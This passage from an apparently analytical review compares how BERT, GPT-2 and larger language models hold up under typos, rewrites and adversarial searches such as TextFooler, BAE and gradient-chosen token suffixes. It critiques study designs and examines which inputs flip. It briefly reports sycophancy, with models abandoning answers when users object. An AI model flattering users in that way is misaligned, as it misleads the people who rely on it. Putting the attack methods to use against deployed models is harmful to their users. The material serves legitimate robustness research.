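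About two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 0.67, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 0.33. On the edited text, GPT-2 scores just above 0.67 and BERT just above 0.33. Both models may have defaulted to a single answer when the text was full of errors, GPT-2 to "paraphrase" and BERT to "not a paraphrase". BERT's default would make some sense, because random errors make two sentences look less alike. If two thirds of the pairs had not been paraphrases, the same behaviour would have given BERT a much higher score than GPT-2.

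GPT-2's score on unedited MRPC text was only about five points higher than a program would get by always answering "paraphrase", so it had little room to fall. Counting each model's answers would show whether it did default to one class.

BERT's relative robustness on WNLI, a small GLUE task about what pronouns refer to, benefits from its low clean accuracy. That accuracy was 0.651, the same as always giving the more common answer in the test set. Its relative robustness was 1.00 when Neerudu and colleagues removed the nouns, removed the verbs or swapped words. On RTE, a two-way task about whether one text follows from another, GPT-2's clean accuracy was 0.567, barely better than a coin toss, and its relative robustness was 1.01 without the nouns. Neerudu and colleagues treat such ratios as a sign of robustness.

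CoLA has a different problem. The model has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and removing the verb usually makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so a competent model should change its answer. BERT's ratio of 0.05 for this edit, compared with 0.24 for GPT-2, is therefore not evidence that BERT is worse.

MRPC and CoLA account for much of GPT-2's lead. Across the five tasks in the table and all eight edits, GPT-2 has the higher ratio in 20 cases, BERT has it in 12, and they tie in eight. Without MRPC and CoLA, BERT has the higher ratio in ten cases and GPT-2 in eight, with six ties. Some of GPT-2's advantages don't come from a low starting point. It handled character changes better than BERT on duplicate questions, and it kept slightly more of its accuracy when nouns were removed on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question (0.87 against 0.82). But T5, which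 has an encoder, did as well as GPT-2 on duplicate questions.

When GPT-2 and T5 wrote questions about a passage, character changes left GPT-2 with 85 per cent of its original score and T5 with 69 per cent. The score measures word overlap with a reference text. T5 still scored higher after the changes, at about 0.28 to GPT-2's 0.22, because it had started at 0.412 and GPT-2 at 0.261.

Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT models that others had already fine-tuned, so some of the differences in robustness between the models may come from how each was fine-tuned.

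### A closer comparison of BERT and GPT-2

Otmakhova and colleagues came closer to a fair test with FLUKE. They fine-tuned BERT (110 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and T5 (220 million) with the same kind of classification layer on each. They also prompted five large decoders without worked examples. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) answer directly, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

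FLUKE has 17 kinds of edit:

- Surface: spelling, capitals and punctuation.
- Word structure: words with prefixes or suffixes, and compounds.
- Sentence structure: passive sentences, swapped roles ("Bob sued Bill" becomes "Bill sued Bob") and phrases added with "and" or "or".
- Meaning: replaced words, including synonyms, idioms and invented words, and negation.
- Discourse: linking words, and words that express approval or disapproval.
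- Language variety: casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.
- Possible biases: old-fashioned words, names and places from regions that are rare in training data, and changes of length.

GPT-4o wrote the edits, and a program discarded those that altered more text than expected. For the four classification tasks, paid annotators then checked that each edit was fluent and made the intended change. They kept 93 per cent of the changes to casual style but only 50 per cent of the changes to prefixes and suffixes. According to the annotators' labels, negation changed the correct answer in 53 per cent of the film reviews, and swapping roles did so in 82 per cent of the sentences about pronouns. For the two generation tasks, the researchers checked the answers themselves and used only 13 kinds of edit. This left about 100 pairs of original and edited text for each edit and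 task.

Using a GPT model to write the test could favour or handicap that model. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o produced a kind of edit and how robust it was to that kind.

The table gives the average unrobustness score U, the percentage of inputs for which the correctness of the model's output changes in either direction. A lower score is better. Models can earn partial marks for finding names.

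| Model | Names in text | What a pronoun refers to | Contradictions in dialogue | Film reviews | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.4 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 6.5 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | – | – |
| T5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
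| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

BERT and GPT-2 don't differ by more than 1.2 points on any task. With about 1,600 pairs per task, chance could easily produce a gap of a point, so these averages are no reason to prefer either model. The paper's overall averages, 8.4 for BERT and 10.6 for GPT-2, suggest a clearer lead for BERT, but they omit some tasks for several kinds of edit. Averaging the four task scores gives 8.9 for BERT, 9.5 for GPT-2 and 8.3 for T5.

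The largest gap between the models is in finding names, and it comes from a single edit. Changing capitals gave GPT-2 a U of 19.3 and BERT a U of 0.9. Without that edit, both models average 7.9. Otmakhova and colleagues list the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, yet its U for this edit was exactly zero on film reviews and dialogue. That would be surprising if the model received "sPoNgEcAsE" and "spongecase" as different tokens. Perhaps the software converted the text to lower case in these tasks, in which case BERT's advantage comes from preprocessing rather than its architecture.

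The same edit can affect GPT-2 much more than BERT on one task and much less on another. Rewriting a text in Singlish changed 26.9 per cent of GPT-2's outcomes and 8.3 per cent of BERT's on a pronoun-interpretation task, but 5.7 per cent of GPT-2's and 20.8 per cent of BERT's on a dialogue task. The two models' 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap on either task. A study that used only one of these tasks could therefore have reported a large and statistically convincing difference between encoders and decoders, with the direction depending on which task it used.

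### The task and the edit matter more

The choice of edit had a much larger effect than the choice between BERT and GPT-2. The next table averages U over all the models tested on each task.

| Edit | Names | Pronouns | Dialogue | Film reviews | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitals | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
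| Replaced words | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Passive sentences | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Singlish | 8.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Unfamiliar names and places | 25.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

Negation caused the most trouble on four of the six tasks and came a close second on the pronoun task, but it had little effect on finding names. Both small models handled it poorly. BERT's U was 29.0 on dialogue and 22.9 on film reviews, while GPT-2's was 39.0 and 20.8. Negation affected the large decoders less, but it still caused errors. GPT-5's U was 25.0 on dialogue and 16.7 on film reviews, and even on school mathematics, where other edits barely affected it, negation raised its U to 7.0. In many of these cases the correct answer had changed but the model's answer had not, so the errors are obstinate.

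With unfamiliar names and places, however, most of the changes in the name-finding task corrected errors, because the models recognised the new names more easily.

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent edits, such as changes of style or syntax, generally expose more weaknesses than spelling errors. Their figures support this for the edits they used, but those edits differ in size. A spelling edit changes a letter or two, whereas rewriting a sentence in Singlish can change all of it. The results therefore don't show that models are more sensitive to grammar than to spelling when each edit changes the same amount of text.

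The large decoders were often more robust than BERT. GPT-5 had the lowest U on pronouns and film reviews, and Llama 3.1 had the lowest on dialogue and names. But GPT-4o was no better than BERT on names or pronouns, and Claude 3.5 did worse than BERT on film reviews (8.0 against 6.5) despite being thousands of times larger. This suggests that the decoder architecture does not provide robustness by itself.

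Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were the most robust models on mathematics, but both did worse than the other three large models on names in text. DeepSeek R1 also had the highest U of all eight models for negation in the pronoun task, at 30.6. When Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 which kind of edit they had applied, its U fell by only 0.2 points on average, and it became slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because it treated the extra information as an instruction.

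However, randomness may explain some of the reasoning models' errors, because Otmakhova and colleagues ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at a temperature of 1 and the other large models at zero. DeepSeek R1's results on names fit this explanation, since its U was at least 8.2 for every edit, while Llama 3.1's fell as low as 1.0.

### A zero per cent success rate from seven attacks

Gidatkar and colleagues report a much larger difference between models than FLUKE does. TextFooler changed 93.75 per cent of BERT's correct answers to wrong ones, while searches failed every time on RoBERTa and on Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Even if these figures were reliable, they wouldn't show that GPT-style models are more robust, because RoBERTa is an encoder with BERT's design and Flan-T5 has both an encoder and a decoder.

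The BERT figure comes from 100 short texts from film reviews. Before the attack, BERT labelled 48 of them correctly, about as many as random guessing would with two possible labels. TextFooler then made it mislabel 45 of those 48. The BERT model that Neerudu and colleagues used scored 93.5 per cent on the same dataset.

Gidatkar and colleagues name the general pretrained version of BERT rather than a fine-tuned classifier, so its classification layer may have been untrained. An untrained layer tends to give the two labels similar scores, so almost any replacement word can reverse the answer. If so, the high success rate would be little evidence of how robust the BERT classifiers that people use are.

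The evidence for RoBERTa is even weaker. It answered seven of 20 inputs correctly, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacements, failed to change any of those seven answers. If the attack's true success rate were 35 per cent, it would fail on all seven about one time in twenty. The summary table also lists RoBERTa's accuracy on unedited inputs as 20 per cent instead of 35, which would leave only four correct answers to attack. Flan-T5's perfect record is also based on an accuracy of 35 per cent, or seven correct answers if it was tested on the same 20 inputs.

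The small sample can't fully explain the difference between the two models. BERT-Attack broke all seven of BERT's correct answers in a sample that appears to be the same size, and if the models were equally robust, chance would hardly ever produce seven successes on one and seven failures on the other. A faulty setup could produce this result, however. If a classifier gives every text the same label, no edit can change its answer, and its accuracy equals the share of texts in the sample with that label.

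It is also unclear whether the two models did the same task. According to the description of the experiment, BERT classified film reviews, while RoBERTa answered questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia. However, RoBERTa's inputs averaged 8.7 words, exactly the same as BERT's under this attack, so RoBERTa may have received film reviews too. In that case, its accuracy of 20 or 35 per cent suggests that it was not a working classifier.

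RoBERTa is also unlikely to be immune, because the edits in the BeamAttack study succeeded against it and Moradi and Samwald measured losses under random edits.

The search sent RoBERTa about 240 queries per input, which measures the attacker's effort. RoBERTa needs no additional computation to withstand an attack, so the query count does not support the conclusion, also drawn by Gidatkar and colleagues, that robustness requires a lot of computation.

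### How much do size and training explain?

Decoders can differ greatly in robustness, so it is risky to judge the whole type by one model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of decoders as classifiers. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion. They gave every model the same kind of classification layer and trained each for three passes through 20,000 examples.

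Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text, using gradients to choose tokens that push the classifier towards the wrong label. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, larger models had no advantage. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help with film reviews but not with spam.

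The spam result is informative because the smallest and largest Pythia models had nearly the same accuracy on unedited messages, at 98 and 99 per cent. A difference in ability therefore can't hide or create much of a difference in robustness. But on unedited film reviews, the smallest model's accuracy was 86 per cent and the largest's was about 96.

FLUKE shows similarly mixed results for edits within the text. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1's average U fell from 10.8 at 8 billion parameters to 4.2 at 70 billion, then rose slightly to 5.5 at 405 billion. Across the same three sizes, U was 10, 2 and 2 for spelling edits, and 22, 17 and 18 for negation. Greater size helped mostly with surface edits, and most of the gain came from the increase to 70 billion parameters.

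Adversarial training, or training a model on examples that an attack has altered, had a more dependable effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90 per cent to below 20. Further rounds reduced it to below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

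In larger models, this protection also extended to tokens placed 90 per cent of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. All of these attacks insert strings of tokens without changing the original words, so their success rates don't directly apply to typos or synonyms.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) edits the words themselves and tests one encoder and two decoders. The BERT-based encoder retrieves passages for a search query, a small Qwen3 decoder reranks them, and a Llama 3.2 decoder scores chatbot responses. The attack edits a bad passage or response for up to 512 steps, trying up to 256 candidates at each step. It succeeds when the bad passage ranks first or the bad response scores higher than the good one.

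The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of search steps, with each failure counted as 512. The simple edits add, drop or swap characters, or duplicate, drop or swap words. The other attack uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. "After" means after training on a combination of altered texts.

| Model | Simple edits, before | Simple edits, after | Token swaps, before | Token swaps, after |
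|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT retriever (base size) | 99.7% (63) | 93.5% (163) | 100% (16) | 100% (24) |
| Qwen3 reranker (0.6 billion) | 94.2% (122) | 80.8% (273) | 97.9% (62) | 94.5% (151) |
| Llama 3.2 scorer (3 billion) | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |

Before adversarial training, the BERT model was the easiest to fool, but it was also the smallest and performed a different task. It computes a vector for each passage without access to the query, while the Qwen3 model processes the query and passage together. The criteria for a successful attack also differed. An edited passage had to beat 8.8 million others to fool the BERT retriever and about 100 to fool the Qwen3 reranker, while an edited response had to beat only one other to fool the Llama model. These differences prevent the experiment from isolating the effect of architecture, which it was not designed to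 do.

Adversarial training can outweigh the original differences between models. Simple edits needed more steps to fool the BERT model after this training than they had needed to fool either decoder before it. But BERT remained the weakest against gradient-guided swaps. The training did little harm to the models' performance on their normal tasks. On a 100-point scale, average quality rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the BERT retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the Llama model.

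The success rates stay high because the search can run for dozens of steps. By then the passage may be badly garbled, so these results measure resistance to persistent attack rather than to small edits. Tamber and colleagues point out that a smaller search budget would make the models look more robust than they are.

Training on one kind of edit also protects unevenly against others. When Tamber and colleagues trained the reranker only on simple edits, it became harder to fool with typos but failed more often when they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, with the failure rate rising from 21.1 to 23.0 per cent. If one model was trained on noisy text and another only on clean text, a difference in their robustness reflects the training more than the difference between encoders and decoders.

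### What a fair test would hold equal

To attribute a difference in robustness to architecture, a study would have to keep five other things equal:

- Size. BERT-base and GPT-2 are close, but Llama 3.1 405B has over 3,000 times as many parameters as BERT.
- Pretraining data. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, and GPT-2 learned from web pages, which probably contain more slang and typing errors.
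- Tokenizer. The experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues suggests that the tokenizer alone can change how much accuracy a model loses to typos.
- Adaptation. A prompted model can lose marks for using the wrong format, while a classification layer always produces a valid label.
- Clean accuracy. A model that starts near the level of guessing has little to lose, as GPT-2 did on MRPC.

None of the studies compared here meets all five conditions.

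| Study | Size | Pretraining data | Tokenizer | Adaptation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neerudu and colleagues, BERT and GPT-2 | Close | Different | Different | Both fine-tuned, by different people | Different on several tasks |
| Otmakhova and colleagues, BERT and GPT-2 | Close | Different | Different | Very similar | Not held equal |
| Otmakhova and colleagues, BERT and large decoders | Very different | Different | Different | Fine-tuned or prompted | Not held equal |
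| Gidatkar and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa | Close | Different | Different | Unclear | Both at or below chance if the task was film reviews |
| Howe and colleagues, Pythia decoders only | Varied on purpose | Same | Same | Same | Close on spam |
| Tamber and colleagues, BERT and two decoders | Different | Different | Different | Fine-tuned for different jobs | Not comparable |

Howe and colleagues used the best controls, but they tested no encoders such as BERT. FLUKE's comparison of BERT and GPT-2 is the closest to a fair test of the two types, and it found hardly any difference in robustness on average.

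Comparing RoBERTa-base with GPT-2 would be a better test. RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters, almost the same number as GPT-2, and uses the same tokenizer vocabulary. It was also trained partly on web pages like those used for GPT-2, though on considerably more text overall. Researchers could fine-tune both models on the same examples, repeat the fine-tuning several times to measure chance variation, and count breaks only on texts that both models answer correctly before the edit. The models would still differ in both architecture and training task, because RoBERTa was trained to restore hidden tokens and GPT-2 to predict the next token. Separating the effects of these two differences would require training new models from scratch.

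## Why does an edit change the answer on some inputs and not on others?

An edit changes a model's answer when it changes the scores enough to put another answer ahead. The margin is the gap between the scores of the top two answers before the edit. An input can therefore be fragile because its margin is small or because edits change its scores a lot.

| Input | Scores before (A, B) | Margin | Scores after (A, B) | Shift towards B | Answer after |
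|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 5 | 4 | 6, 7 | 5 | B |
| 2 | 6, 5 | 1 | 5.9, 5.2 | 0.3 | A |
| 3 | 6, 5 | 1 | 3, 2 | 0 | A |

Input 1 has the largest margin but is the only one to flip, because the edit moves its scores by 5 in B's favour. Input 2 has a margin of 1 but keeps its answer because the shift is only 0.3. Both of input 3's scores fall by 3, so the gap between them doesn't change. With more than two options, the answer flips if any other option gains on the chosen answer by more than the gap between them before the edit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives this condition for a model's choice of next token.

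The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompts of models that take both images and text changed the margin m for "yes" over "no" to roughly a·m + b. If a is 0.8 and b is −1.2, every "yes" with a margin below 1.5 turns into "no", while every "no" stays "no". An input whose answer changes under this edit might keep its answer under one that shifts the margin in the opposite direction.

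### How well does the margin predict flips?

The margin predicts flips best when the disturbance is tiny and the text stays the same. For example, running a prompt in a batch with others slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen2.5 model, first run alone and then in batches of 32. The 62 choices that flipped were all among the 4.3 per cent with the smallest margins, but about 96 per cent of the roughly 1,400 choices in that group did not flip.

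Margins predict flips less well when the disturbance is larger. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured how well small token margins identify the answers that flip when the software serving a model changes. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped item ranks as more at risk than a randomly chosen unflipped one, was 0.89 for changes that should make no mathematical difference. It was 0.78 for a switch to coarser 8-bit numbers, which also flipped items with moderate margins. Text edits replace whole tokens, so their effects are probably larger and more uneven than those of rounding.

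Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested text edits on six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 decoders across seven kinds of French task. They dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added typos from neighbouring keys. Each text had a light version and a heavy version, which kept the light edits and added more, up to about 10 per cent of words for accents and typos. Correct answers that became wrong were concentrated in the quarter of inputs with the smallest margin between the model's two most probable answers.

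One example shows how an edit can weaken an answer without changing it. Qwen3-14B was asked to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Removing a few accents from the question changed the probability of the correct answer, 300, but the model still chose it. Removing one more accent made it choose a different option. A study that records only final answers would count the first edit as harmless.

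The margin is still an incomplete guide to which answers will change, because most inputs may have large margins, and even rare flips among them can add up. Suppose a tenth of questions have small margins and flip 18 per cent of the time, while the rest flip 2 per cent of the time. Each group would then account for half of the flips. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern when users objected to the answers of eleven leading models. The effects were several times larger near a model's decision boundary, but items on which the model was certain still accounted for about half of the most-affected totals. Objections are a much stronger intervention than typos, so the proportions may differ for small edits.

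Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, also link confidence to stability. They put each question into 12 prompt templates and score it by the share of template pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. A question answered correctly in all 12 templates scores 0, and one answered correctly in six scores 36/66, or 0.55. Scores were lower on questions where the model had higher confidence in the correct answer. However, this confidence differs from the margin. A model that firmly prefers a wrong answer gives the correct one a low probability, yet it may stay wrong in every template and score 0.

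### What determines the size of the shift?

The same edit can move one input's scores much further than another's. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, express this with an approximate upper bound:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

Here p is the probability of the correct answer, Δh is the change the edit makes to the model's internal vector for the prompt, and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly log p responds to small changes in that vector. If an edit moves the vector by 4 units and the gradient has length 0.5, log p can change by up to 2. With a gradient of length 0.1, the same movement can change log p by at most 0.4.

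Liu and Chu applied this to 11 small decoders, including GPT-2. On open-ended instructions, typos moved the internal vector most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with equivalents. Liu and Chu attribute the effect of typos to the way typos break up tokens. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to have a higher ProSA score.

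An edit may not flip the answer even when the bound is high, because the vector may move in a direction that hardly affects the answer. The formula is also reliable only for small movements. It measures change in the probability of one answer rather than the gap between two, so the drop in A's score doesn't distinguish inputs 1 and 3 in the example. SALMAN, which ranks inputs using a model's internal representations, is another method meant to estimate sensitivity without trying many edits.

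### The smallest edit that changes the answer

A search can measure the combined effect of margin and sensitivity by looking for the smallest edit that flips an input. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, define an adversarial attack in general as this kind of minimisation. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, turn it into a score for single inputs. For a text x and a classifier F, the minimum edit size is

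δ(x) = min G(x, x̃), over all x̃ in A(x) with F(x̃) ≠ F(x)

A(x) is the set of edited versions of a text x that a search's replacement rules allow, and G is the distance between the original and the edited text. G is typically one minus the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors, so an edit is small if the estimated meaning stays close to the original, even if many letters change. If three allowed edits change the model's answer on a review, at distances of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, the review's minimum edit size is 0.12.

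Raina and Gales call an input attackable if the smallest edit that changes the model's answer has a size below 0.15, and robust if that size is above 0.35. They use a strict limit for attackable inputs and a generous one for robust inputs because the usual limits allow unnatural edits. An input is universally attackable if it is attackable for every model in the study.

They fine-tuned four encoders of about 110 million parameters each (BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on two datasets of short texts. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the other dataset contains tweets labelled with one of six emotions. They then tried to predict which test inputs TextFooler could easily attack on ELECTRA, without running TextFooler on those inputs or giving the detector any access to ELECTRA:

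1. They ran TextFooler on 872 reviews and 2,000 tweets to find each text's minimum edit size for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa.
2. For each of these three models, they trained a small network with one hidden layer. Its input was the model's final-layer vector for a text (the embedding), and its output was the probability that the text was attackable.
3. For each new text, they averaged the three networks' probabilities. They also raised the average to a power, because fewer inputs remain attackable as the number of models grows. This doesn't change the order of the inputs.

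They compared this detector with two simpler methods that flag the inputs with the least confident predictions. One uses ELECTRA's confidence, and the other uses the average confidence of the other three models. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attackable) and recall (the share of attackable inputs that are flagged).

| Inputs to find | Dataset | ELECTRA's confidence | Other models' confidence | Detector |
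|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable for ELECTRA | SST-2 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 |
| Attackable for ELECTRA | Tweets | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Attackable for all four models | SST-2 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| Attackable for all four models | Tweets | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
| Attackable for ELECTRA alone | SST-2 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| Attackable for ELECTRA alone | Tweets | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.055 |

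An F1 of 0.281 is low in absolute terms, but universally attackable reviews are rare. If p is their share of all reviews, flagging every review would give an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Each method's F1 is its best over all thresholds, including one that flags everything, so the confidence method's F1 of 0.103 implies that p is at most about 5 per cent. The detector's 0.281 could mean, for example, that it finds 28 per cent of the universally attackable reviews and that 28 per cent of the reviews it flags are universally attackable. The flagged reviews would then be universally attackable at least five times as often as reviews in general.

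The first row is the clearest test of the margin. With only two labels, ranking reviews by ELECTRA's confidence is the same as ranking them by its margin, and this ranking was much worse than the detector at finding reviews that were easy to attack on ELECTRA. This fits the account above, since a review with a small margin may have no permitted replacement that moves the scores in the right direction. At finding texts that could be attacked only on ELECTRA, the detector was no better than confidence for tweets and barely better for reviews. It evidently learned something about texts that are fragile for several models, but the experiment doesn't identify which features of those texts it used.

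### Different searches find different fragile inputs

The detector's advantage disappeared when Raina and Gales tested it against another search, BAE, which uses BERT to propose replacement words. On SST-2, the detector and both confidence methods had the same F1, 0.555, for universally attackable inputs. A method that flagged every review would get the same score if 38 per cent of them were attackable, so probably none of the methods could distinguish attackable reviews from the rest.

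The two searches also produced almost unrelated rankings of inputs by minimum edit size. Raina and Gales compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found values from 0.03 to 0.17 across three models and two datasets. A review that TextFooler could flip with a tiny edit was therefore hardly more likely than others to be one that BAE could flip with a tiny edit.

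Combining searches gives a similar result. Raina and Gales ran TextFooler, BAE, a search based on WordNet synonyms and a genetic search on the reviews that each model had labelled correctly. The last column shows the share of reviews on which all four would fail if their successes were independent, calculated from the individual success rates.

| Model | Best single search succeeds (%) | At least one search succeeds (%) | Resist all four (%) | Expected to resist if independent (%) |
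|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7 | 96.1 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| XLNet | 79.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| RoBERTa | 85.4 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ELECTRA | 76.1 | 97.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Only 3.9 per cent of BERT's correct answers survived all four searches. At least 19 per cent would have survived if the searches had all succeeded on the same reviews, so many reviews that resist one search fall to another. But 3.9 per cent is still 13 times what we would expect if the searches succeeded independently, which suggests that a few inputs are robust against all four. The detector's results partly support this. Even under BAE, the detector was better than confidence at finding universally robust reviews (0.250 against 0.129 for the better confidence method), but it failed to find robust tweets.

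These searches used their default rules, which Morris and colleagues found too loose to preserve meaning, so the table doesn't show that 96 per cent of reviews have a damaging edit that a reader would accept.

Raina and Gales explain the disagreement by the different replacements that each search permits. If only one of them can swap "superb" for a word that the classifier treats as negative, only that search will change the answer with a small edit. But the true disagreement may be smaller than the measured one. TextFooler's edit size uses distances between words and between sentences, while BAE's uses only the distance between sentences. Neither search tries every permitted edit, so each can miss the smallest one, and these errors weaken the correlation between their results. Running the same search twice with different random choices would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

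In *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, the searches' results agreed more often. On a dataset of online comments, it was not uncommon for all 12 search methods to succeed on the same text. That doesn't prove that the same texts are fragile under different methods, because if each method succeeded on 90 per cent of texts independently, all 12 would still succeed on 28 per cent of them.

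Decoders, too, respond very differently to different kinds of edit. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested four models on six datasets and scored the consistency of their answers, with a maximum of 1. Consistency averaged 0.927 under spelling errors and 0.936 under word substitutions, but only 0.407 when the answer options changed order, so many questions must have been stable under misspelling but unstable under reordering. Calling such a question fragile without naming the edit would be misleading.

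### Do the same inputs flip in different models?

Related encoders often share fragile inputs, as Qin and colleagues found with pairs of upstream and downstream classifiers. But the same edit may not work on both models. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), texts that a search had edited to fool one model lowered the accuracy of other models by only 16 per cent on average. A new search on those models might have changed the answers on many more of the same inputs by using different words.

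For decoders, the evidence is less direct. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, asked models the same questions about financing documents 20 times without any edit, at a temperature of 0.7. Answers that vary between runs suggest that two or more answers have similar probabilities, in which case a small edit should most easily change the answer. Across ten models, an average of 18.7 per cent of one model's five least stable questions were also among another model's ten least stable, about nine times the share expected by chance. Among questions of similar difficulty, the overlap was still 5.6 times chance.

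Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They compared seven decoders and took the results as a sign that which requests are sensitive to wording depends mostly on the model. They gave each model 11 wordings of each request and called the request sensitive if the quality of the answers differed by more than a set amount. For each pair of models, they divided the number of requests that were sensitive for both by the number that were sensitive for at least one. This ratio averaged below 0.2 across all pairs, though it was higher for models from the same family.

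That overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were sensitive. If 30 per cent were sensitive for each of two unrelated models, chance would produce an overlap of about 0.18. If only 10 per cent were, chance would produce about 0.05, and an overlap close to 0.2 would indicate a strong shared tendency. A stricter definition of sensitivity shrinks both groups, which also lowers the overlap expected by chance. Cao and colleagues found less overlap at stricter thresholds, but this doesn't establish that the most sensitive requests are unique to each model. Their result is compatible with Alam's, because two models can share far more sensitive inputs than chance predicts even when most of each model's sensitive inputs aren't shared.

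Cao and colleagues also looked for the wording that each model handles worst, which is a different problem from finding fragile inputs. For a given request, the worst wording was almost never the same for all seven models. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, did not consistently predict poor results, since less expected wordings did better about as often as they did worse. When four of the models had to pick the better of a request's best and worst wordings, the most accurate model was right 58.9 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) has since introduced a dataset for predicting how well a model will respond to particular wordings.

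The overlap in which questions different models change their answers on is clearer for small changes to images. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, also changed its answer on 31 of them. The odds that Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer were about five times as high on questions where the Qwen model changed its answer as on the others. Typos might not show the same overlap, because different models can split the same misspelled word into different tokens.

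The results suggest that fragility depends on the combination of input, model and kind of edit. The margin depends only on the input and the model, while the shift also depends on the edit. Some inputs seem more fragile than others across models, but this shared fragility is too weak to identify most of a particular model's flips. Changing the search method alters the ranking of inputs so much that a list of fragile inputs from one method doesn't reliably predict the results of another.

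Direct evidence for typos and synonyms on GPT-style models is missing. Brittlebench's variance scores, for example, don't show whether the same questions flipped in different models. These studies also don't test whether the inputs that are fragile for a BERT classifier are fragile for a GPT-style model. Answering both questions would require testing both types of model on the same inputs with the same edits, and repeating the runs to separate flips caused by the edits from those caused by chance.

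### Length and difficulty

Longer inputs give a search more places to make changes. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) introduced a search that worked better against BERT on long reviews, while on short ones it replaced around two words. Whether long reviews are more fragile than short ones also depends on whether edit size is measured as a share of the words or as a number of words. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler changed a smaller share of the words in long film reviews than in short ones, but more words in total, about 13 compared with three.

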